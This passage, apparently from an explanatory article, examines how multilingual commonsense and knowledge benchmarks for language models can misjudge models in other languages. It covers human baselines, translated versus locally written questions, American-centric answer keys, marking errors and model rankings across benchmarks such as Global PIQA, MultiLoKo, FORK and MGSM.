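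Anchors can also link separate tests. Global PIQA's parallel questions could serve as anchors for its independently written ones, since the same models answered both. Testers could estimate the models' ability in Lingala from the parallel questions and then see how difficult the independently written questions are for models of that ability. Judging by the best scores, the independently written questions would be hard in Lingala and easy in Isoko.

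However, this would not show why a question is hard. The method assumes that both kinds of question measure the same ability, but local questions are written to test local knowledge as well. A question that nobody in Kinshasa could answer would count as hard, and so would one that everybody there could answer but the models could not.

### What would local people score?

A human baseline addresses that uncertainty. If Lingala speakers who had not written the questions scored 97% on them, the models' 72% would show a lack of knowledge or language skill. If the speakers scored 75%, many of the questions would be obscure or wrong.

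*Global PIQA* reports results for 15 people in 12 language varieties. They averaged 95.1% accuracy, and nobody scored below 91%. Most of these figures come from groups that chose to test their own questions, and such groups were probably more careful than average. None of the 12 varieties is from sub-Saharan Africa, where the parallel scores are lowest, and none is Sundanese or Manipuri.

The organizers used one of these checks after some models scored lower than expected in Mandarin. GPT-5, for example, scored below 90%, although plenty of Chinese text is available for training. A native speaker who took the test scored 95% in simplified characters and 93% in traditional ones, so most of the questions were answerable and the low scores came at least partly from the models. The organizers also revised questions where the speaker disagreed with the answer key.

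Testing one speaker per language is enough to detect a badly flawed set of questions, but not to compare scores precisely. With 100 questions, a score of 95% has a standard error of about 2 points, and another speaker might score higher or lower because they know different things. The choice of speaker matters especially for Lingala, because many of its questions are about rural life, and someone from Kinshasa may know no more than a language model about topics such as cooking termites. Testers would need several speakers from different places, and should report how much their scores differed.

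Human baselines do not make two languages fully comparable either, because both the participants and the questions differ. Still, a gap between a model and local people of 20 points in one language and 2 points in another would be better evidence of a difference in the model's ability than its scores alone.

### Translating local questions into English

English translations of local questions can help separate weak language ability from missing knowledge, as they did for CulturalRiddles. Two other benchmarks use such translations to compare languages, although both test more than common sense.

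*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) contains 500 factual questions in each of 31 languages. The researchers took paragraphs from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each language. Annotators rated how local the topics were, from a singer unknown outside Sweden to YouTube, and the researchers discarded the more global ones. Native speakers wrote questions with one short answer, and two other people checked each answer. Translators then translated the questions into English, and translated those originally written in English into the other 30 languages.

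The models date from 2024 or earlier and are now outdated. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 34.4%, with a gap of almost 35 points between its best and worst languages. When the local questions were asked in English, Bengali rose from 26th place to 4th among the languages and Hindi from 14th to 5th, so the models' weak Bengali and Hindi probably lowered those scores more than the difficulty of the questions did. Most languages moved only a few places.

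Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, had the second-highest average score, ahead of languages with far more text online. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its questions were less complex. Scores on the English translations support this, because Tagalog fell by no more than five places in the ranking. If the models had scored well because they were unusually good at Tagalog, the advantage should have disappeared in English.

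Translating questions into English does not entirely remove the effect of language, though. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 6 points more accurate on local questions in the local language than in English, and GPT-4o was 3 points more accurate. Models may answer a question about a Bengali radio station more accurately in Bengali because their training text about it was probably in Bengali. A low score in English can therefore mean that the questions are hard or that the models would answer them better in the local language.

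Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% on the English questions because the marking program could not read most of its English replies. This made the model appear to do 24 points better in the local language. Hupkes and Bogoychev noticed the problem and left the model out of the comparison, but a smaller formatting problem could easily be mistaken for a difference in knowledge.

The two-way translation also made it possible to compare local questions with translated English ones in the same language. For some languages, a single model's scores on the two sets differed by more than 20 points, although the ranking of the models stayed the same. These differences again reflect both local knowledge and how difficult each group of writers' questions were.

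*MultiNRC* has 1,055 questions, originally written in French, Spanish or Chinese. Only the mathematical and cultural questions have English versions, because the wordplay and grammar questions would have lost their point in translation. One mathematical question is about a French contract in which the buyer of a house pays its elderly owner monthly until her death. Fourteen models from 2025 and earlier answered the mathematical questions in both versions, and the advantage of English in their average accuracy varied a lot with the original language.

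| Original language | In the original language (%) | In English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 29.8 | 30.8 |
| Chinese | 23.3 | 35.8 |
| Spanish | 18.7 | 37.8 |

The Spanish questions have the lowest scores when each set is in its original language but the highest when all the sets are in English, so the original-language scores alone are not enough to tell which questions are hardest.

The way the researchers selected the questions can't explain much of this improvement. They kept a question only if at least three of five models had failed it in the original language, so those five would probably have improved somewhat on any second attempt. But they gained 18 points on average when the Spanish questions were asked in English, and the other nine models, which weren't used in the selection, gained 20.

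The translators may have contributed more. Their instructions were to preserve the logic of a question rather than its exact words, so they may have made some local terms clearer. MultiNRC attributes the gain to models recalling the relevant background knowledge more reliably in English, and gives examples where this seems to have happened. Both explanations could be true, and testing the models on a literal translation of the same questions would help to separate the two effects.

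Global PIQA could support a similar test, since its contributors corrected English translations for 92.6% of the independently written questions. The translations were meant to make the questions readable for outsiders, and most of the contributors are not professional translators. Still, if the best score on the Lingala questions stayed near 72% when they were asked in English, the models' poor Lingala would be an unlikely cause of the low score. Testing Lingala speakers on the originals would then show whether the problem lay in the questions or the models.

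### Comparing models instead of languages

Separate sets of questions are much better suited to comparing models within one language than to comparing scores across languages. If two models answer the same Lingala questions, the customs covered, the question writers and the mistakes in the answer key are the same for both.

*MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions collected separately in several languages, reports results for newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 67.3 on the Portuguese questions and 11.3 on the Chinese ones, while the Chinese model Doubao 2.0 Pro scores 56.1 and 55.7. Claude's scores alone don't show that it is worse in Chinese than in Portuguese, because the Chinese questions might be harder. But Doubao scores about the same on both sets, so Claude is much weaker relative to Doubao in Chinese than in Portuguese.

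To see why this comparison works, suppose a model's score is its ability in a language minus the difficulty *d* of that language's questions. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the abilities of two models in the language, the difference between their scores is

(*a*₁ − *d*) − (*a*₂ − *d*) = *a*₁ − *a*₂

Subtracting one model's score from another's on the same questions cancels out the difficulty of those questions, so testers can compare the gap between two models in one language with the gap in another. For example, the specialized Southeast Asian models led BLOOMZ on COPAL-ID but not on XCOPA.

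The result is only approximate, because percentages do not follow this formula exactly. Two models that both score near 100% will have similar scores even if one is much more capable. The questions may also favor one model for reasons other than knowledge. If the writers for one language used a chatbot to adjust the difficulty, that chatbot may be at a disadvantage in that language but not in the others.

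## How do English-centric benchmarks misjudge models in other languages?

Separately written questions are slow to produce and hard to compare across languages, so developers still often test their models on translated English ones. Such benchmarks are English-centric whatever language the questions appear in. Suppose a model scores 80% on American commonsense questions translated into Indonesian, and its developer wants to know how well it will serve people in Jakarta. The result can mislead the developer in four ways:

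- The score may be too high, because the model knows the American customs in the questions but not the Indonesian ones that its users will ask about.
- The score may be too low, because the translation garbled some questions or the American answer is wrong in Indonesia.
- The benchmark may rank models in the wrong order, so the developer picks a worse one for Indonesian users.
- The difference between the English and Indonesian scores may overstate or understate how much worse the model is for Indonesians.

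### How much of MMLU is about the West?

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) examined how much local content a translated benchmark carries, using MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Its results apply to commonsense benchmarks only by analogy, because exams test what people study rather than what everyone picks up from daily life.

They drew 50 questions at random from each subject, 2,850 in total, and had 200 annotators read them in English and mark whether a correct answer required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. At least three people judged each question, and a label counted if at least half of them applied it. The paper calls questions with any of the three labels culturally sensitive, meaning culturally specific, and the rest culturally agnostic.

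By this measure, 792 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive. The share was 68% in the humanities but only about 3% in science and mathematics. Most of the sensitive questions were about the West:

| Label | Most common values |
|---|---|
| Region | North America 64.5%, Europe 20.4% |
| Culture | Western 86.5%, South Asian 4.0%, East Asian 3.1%, Middle Eastern 2.7% |
| Country, within Western culture | United States 73.9%, United Kingdom 8% |

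In one of the sensitive questions, the test-taker must pick the false statement about voting behaviour in the United States, so its subject is obviously American. A commonsense question about what to wear to a wedding names no country, so annotators could more easily miss its local content. A similar count of sensitive questions in a commonsense benchmark might therefore be too low.

Singh and colleagues also published all of MMLU in 42 languages, with professional translations in 14, volunteers' corrections in 11 and unedited machine translation in 16. They improved the translations but added no questions about other places, so the Hindi version still has questions about American voters.

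### Scores that are too high

A model can do well on translated questions by treating American customs as normal, because the answer keys are based on the same assumption. *FORK* (Palta and Rudinger, 2023) tests for this bias with 184 English questions about tipping, eating utensils and other food customs. Each question has two options, one that fits the United States and one that fits another country, usually China, Japan or India.

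Of the 184 questions, 31 name no country. For example, one asks when people drink soup during a meal, with the options "before the main dish" (American) and "after the main dish" (Chinese). Another 70 only hint at the country, for instance by asking about Cantonese seafood soup. The remaining 83 name a country or a well-known city.

Palta wrote the questions by hand, using blogs, travel guides and web searches. To check them, two people from each of the United States, China and India then answered questions. The American pair agreed on all of theirs, the Chinese pair on 97% and the Indian pair on 76%. The Indian pair disagreed about tipping, which varies within India.

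Palta and Rudinger trained the seven models, which date from 2018 to 2021, on CommonsenseQA. When no country was named, the models chose the American option 70% of the time on average. The table shows their average accuracy on the other questions, where chance is 50%.

| How the question indicates the country | About the United States (%) | About other countries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| By a hint | 57.1 | 44.4 |
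| By name | 74.7 | 48.0 |

Even when the question named a country other than the United States, the models did no better than guessing. RoBERTa-large seems to have mostly ignored the country. It chose the American option for 90% of the questions that named no country, all 13 that named the United States and 77% of the 70 that named another country.

Results varied widely between models around these averages. DistilBERT showed no preference for American answers when no country was named, and RoBERTa-base did better on questions that named other countries than on those that named the United States. The question sets are small, and many questions differ only in the name of a dish or a city, so they are not independent. The experiment also has no comparison with models trained on other data, so the models may have picked up some of their American assumptions from CommonsenseQA.

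Newer models still have this habit, but in a milder form. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age. The questions were in 12 languages and named no country, and the models could answer freely. Outside English, 50% of the replies included the American answer. If the models had favoured no country, only 26% would have, since the American answer is sometimes also the local one.

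However, models replaced the local answer with the American one in only 6.5% of replies. In 17.5%, they gave the correct local answer but added the American one unnecessarily. Someone in Jakarta would find that reply odd but could still use it. The questions are mostly about laws, dates and measurements, so the figures for customs could differ.

Multiple-choice tests may understate how much models favor the norms of English-speaking countries. In *The Culture Within* (2026), three open-weight models followed those norms more closely than the norms of other countries. The gap was 22 to 26 points when the models wrote their own answers, but between −1 and 11 points when they chose from options. When the prompt described the relevant values, also naming the country reduced the gap in written answers from 20 points or more to about 6 or 7. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable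 in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models, especially small ones, answer better in English with the culture named than in the local language without it. The models evidently have some local knowledge that they don't use unless the prompt points to it. Translated American questions can't reveal this weakness, because the American answer is the correct one.

It is harder to say how much all this inflates scores. In Global MMLU, large open-weight models averaged 66.8% on the sensitive questions and 61.6% on the agnostic ones. This gap isn't good evidence that Western content helped them, because the sensitive questions come mostly from the humanities, which these models find easier than science. In a smaller version with a more even mix of subjects and 200 questions of each kind, the models did better on the agnostic ones.

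MultiLoKo allows a more direct comparison because it includes both local and translated questions. For the three best models, Hupkes and Bogoychev found large differences between the two in individual languages, but these went in both directions and averaged less than one point. Translated questions therefore did not inflate scores overall, but their scores could be badly misleading for a particular language. As with COPAL-ID's score gap, some of the difference probably comes from the question writers.

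### Scores that are too low

An American answer key also penalizes a model that gives the right answer for the user's own country. Suppose someone translated the 44 questions from *Location Not Found* and kept the American answers as the key. A model that always gave the correct local answer would score only about 26%, the share of local answers that match the American ones, while a model that always gave the American answer would score 100%.

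Mor-Lan and colleagues chose questions whose answers vary between countries, so theirs is an extreme case. XCOPA's translators disagreed for cultural reasons on only two of its 100 validation questions. If the answer key were wrong on both in some language, a model with perfect local knowledge would lose two points. The loss could be larger in a set with more questions about customs, such as tipping or weddings.

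Making a model better at local customs could lower its score on a translated benchmark if the answer key includes answers that are right in the US but wrong in Iceland. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks? A Case Study of LLM Evaluation in Icelandic* (2026) similarly argues that unadapted translations may reward English-oriented reasoning.

Bad translation is a more common reason for low scores. Hupkes and Bogoychev had MultiLoKo's English questions translated both by people and by Google Translate. All 11 models averaged lower on the machine translations, by 0.4 to 5.8 points. For most models, the drop in the worst-affected language was about 20 points.

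In Russian, Swedish and Urdu, however, models scored higher on the machine translations. Du and colleagues also found machine translations easier, in tests where a language model had done the translating. MultiLoKo used Google Translate sentence by sentence, and a language model may make fewer mistakes that leave a question unanswerable. The use of machine translation is therefore not enough to tell whether a benchmark's scores are too low.

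### Models in the wrong order

Singh and colleagues report that model rankings change with the type of question. They ranked 14 models on the full sample of 2,850 questions, then on the sensitive and agnostic questions separately. According to the paper, rankings shifted by an average of 7.3 positions on the sensitive questions and 3.7 on the agnostic ones. Such shifts can mislead a developer choosing between models, whereas scores that were all five points too low would leave the order unchanged.

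The detailed results show that the average shifts of 7.3 positions on the sensitive questions and 3.7 on the agnostic ones are totals for all 14 models in a language. Per model, the average shift is only about half a position on the sensitive questions (7.3/14) and a quarter of a position on the agnostic ones (3.7/14). If each model had moved 7.3 positions on average, the two rankings would have almost nothing in common. In Chinese, for example, the shifts on the sensitive questions total 16 positions, and no model moves more than three.

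Even these small shifts may have little to do with culture. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the full sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall ranking. The sensitive set is smaller, so its ranking is less stable. It also has more humanities questions (56%, compared with 23% of the full sample) and fewer science and mathematics questions (3%, compared with 33%). Qwen 2.5 7B drops on the sensitive questions in 11 of the 16 languages with human translations, including English, but this would also happen if the model were better at mathematics than at history.

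The sensitive questions are also mostly about the West. If a model's rank rises on these questions in Hindi, it probably knows more American history than the other models, which doesn't help much in choosing a model for India.

Thellmann and colleagues found even less change with 29 models and five Nordic and Baltic languages. They ranked the models on the sensitive and agnostic questions in translated MMLU and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which was between 0.91 and 0.94. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that change order is

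(1 − τ) / 2

or about 3% to 5% here.

Tests first written in the local language are a better check, since they contain local knowledge that MMLU lacks. Thellmann and colleagues compared how 29 models ranked on translated MMLU and on Denmark's citizenship tests, where about 95% of the questions are culturally sensitive. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.82, which means about 9% of model pairs changed order. But the models range from under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters, and almost any test can separate the smallest from the largest. Only three models were in the top five on both tests, so a translated test is less reliable for choosing among the best few models, which is the choice developers usually face.

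Large models tend to do well on every test, so two tests can rank models similarly even if the tests have little in common. To allow for this, Thellmann and colleagues first predicted each model's score on a local test from its size and its score on Belebele, a reading test in the same language. They then checked whether adding the translated MMLU score improved the prediction. It clearly did for four of the seven local tests. The evidence was weaker for the Danish citizenship tests and a small set of Estonian exam questions, and adding the score did not significantly improve the prediction for questions about Swedish people and events.

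### Do benchmark rankings match people's judgements?

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, collected 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that contain non-English benchmarks. About 61% of the benchmarks used text in its original language, and 13% used human translations. The researchers also ranked 30 models on eight widely used benchmarks and compared these rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous replies.

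The comparison covered Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlation for each benchmark, where 1 means the models rank in the same order as on Chatbot Arena and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. The HellaSwag figures leave out Chinese.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM | school mathematics | 0.71 to 0.86 |
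| ARC | school science | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| HellaSwag | what happens next in everyday scenes | 0.68 to 0.81 |
| TruthfulQA | resisting common misconceptions | 0.55 to 0.77 |
| XNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 0.23 to 0.59 |
| Global MMLU | exam questions, better translations | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| MMLU | exam questions, machine translation | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| XQuAD | finding answers in a passage | 0.11 to 0.30 |

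Wu and colleagues also tested the models on CMMLU, a set of questions from Chinese exams. Its correlation with the Chinese votes was 0.68, compared with 0.47 for machine-translated MMLU and 0.49 for Global MMLU. They conclude that translation is not enough and that local benchmarks match human judgements better.

This conclusion rests on one local benchmark in one language. With 30 models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.43 to 0.84 for a correlation of 0.68 and roughly 0.14 to 0.71 for a correlation of 0.47. The intervals overlap a lot, but both tests used the same models, so the difference between the correlations may be more certain than the overlap suggests.

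The correlations in the table also make it doubtful that translation is the main problem. In Chinese, machine-translated ARC had a correlation of 0.82, higher than CMMLU's. HellaSwag, the closest of the eight to a commonsense benchmark, is also machine-translated and reached at least 0.68 in four languages. A benchmark's subject seems to matter more than whether it is translated. Global MMLU, which is better translated than MMLU, had correlations at most 0.03 higher.

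A high correlation with Chatbot Arena votes is also limited evidence that a benchmark is good. Users vote on replies to their own prompts and may prefer one for its length or style. Their prompts mostly involve writing, followed by commonsense reasoning and programming, and Wu and colleagues caution that these users may not represent the general public. Thellmann and colleagues object that the comparison does not control for general model strength, which could make a benchmark agree with the votes even if it tested nothing specific to the language or country. The correlation also depends only on the order of the models, so it would be the same if every German score were 20 points too low.

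Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that a benchmark made of local questions can also disagree with the votes. Scores on INCLUDE, a set of exam questions from many countries in their original languages, had a correlation of −0.26 with ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). But they compared only three open-weight models, each with and without extended reasoning, and six results are too few to distinguish −0.26 from a moderate positive correlation. The result is a reason not to assume that scores on local questions will match people's preferences, though it doesn't refute Wu and colleagues.

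### Gaps between languages that are too large or too small

A fault that affects a model's score in only one language distorts the measured gap between that language and others. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems that professional translators put into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 95.2% in Swahili but 80.0% in French, so weak French was unlikely to explain the low score.

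The program that marked the answers expected English number formats. In French and several other languages, people may write two thousand as "2.000", which the program read as 2. Correcting the marking raised GPT-5's French score by about 10 points, and correcting faulty questions added another 8.4. In the German version, for example, a discount on every second glass had become a discount on each additional glass. After all the corrections, which also raised the English score by 2 points, the gap between English and French was 1.2 points, or three questions.

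In Bengali, the marking program failed because some models wrote their answers in Bengali numerals. Gemma 3 27B's score rose from 45.2% to 91.2% after the corrections. Multiple-choice questions avoid most problems with number formats, but a program still has to find the chosen option in the reply.

The corrections may have gone too far. Peter and colleagues looked for faulty translations among the questions that most of the strong models had failed. They retranslated these questions and retested the models. If the models still failed, they repeated the process or reworded the English question. This fixes bad questions, but it could also remove fair ones that were too hard for the models in that language. The remaining gap of 1.2 points is therefore probably an underestimate.

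Differences in wording can also be mistaken for differences between languages. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether ten models favour stereotypes in eight languages. Every model had a lower average stereotype score in the other languages than in English. Kumar also reworded the English questions to see how much wording alone changed the scores. In Hindi, Korean and Swahili, the drop was clearly larger than rewording could explain.

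But the scores of individual questions changed a great deal in translation. The correlation between a question's English score and its translated score was only 0.23, compared with 0.48 between two English wordings. Kumar concludes that a lower average does not show that a model is fairer in the other language. Comparing two English wordings would also be useful for commonsense questions. If rewording them in English changed accuracy by three points, a three-point gap between English and Tamil could be due to wording alone.

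Translated questions can also make the gap look too small, because they leave out local content. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of everyday questions about American life in English, 88% of the same questions translated into Indonesian, and only 70% of the questions Indonesians ask about life in Indonesia. The translated benchmark would show a gap of two points, although Indonesians asking about their own country would get correct answers 20 points less often than Americans asking about theirs. Better translation would not reveal this difference, because none of the benchmark's questions are about Indonesia.

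### What translated questions still measure well

Much commonsense knowledge is the same in most countries. Annotators found no local content in 72% of the MMLU sample, and XCOPA's translators mostly agreed on the answers. An American answer key is usually right in Jakarta too for questions about why ice melts or why a child is crying. If a model answers such a question correctly in English but incorrectly in an accurate Indonesian translation, cultural differences probably didn't cause the error.

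Translated questions are also useful for detecting when a model barely understands a language. On Global PIQA's parallel questions, the best model scored near chance in Ekpeye, which is far too low for a few awkward translations to explain. The corrected version of MGSM shows smaller but still substantial weaknesses. Gemma 3 12B scored 97.2% in English and 85.2% in Swahili, and OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B scored 99.6% and 81.2%.

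The strongest models now score almost equally well across languages on translated questions, at least in languages with plenty of text. On the corrected version of MGSM, the highest and lowest scores across 11 languages differed by 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of them scored highest in English. Two of the Gemini models tested on Macaron also did about equally well in English and the local languages.

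Skorobogat and colleagues examined a large Qwen model's mistakes on INCLUDE to see whether it had misunderstood the questions. In Bengali and Chinese, over 96% of its mistakes came from missing or incorrect facts. If such a model scores about as well on translated questions as on the English originals, that is probably good evidence that it understands both languages, but its local knowledge may still be poor.

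Models still have trouble understanding and writing languages with little text. Skorobogat and colleagues had models translate English passages into other languages and back, then scored how well the results kept the original meaning. Leading open-weight models scored above 88 out of 100 for widely spoken languages but below 50 for low-resource ones. A score under 80 usually means that a person should check the translation.
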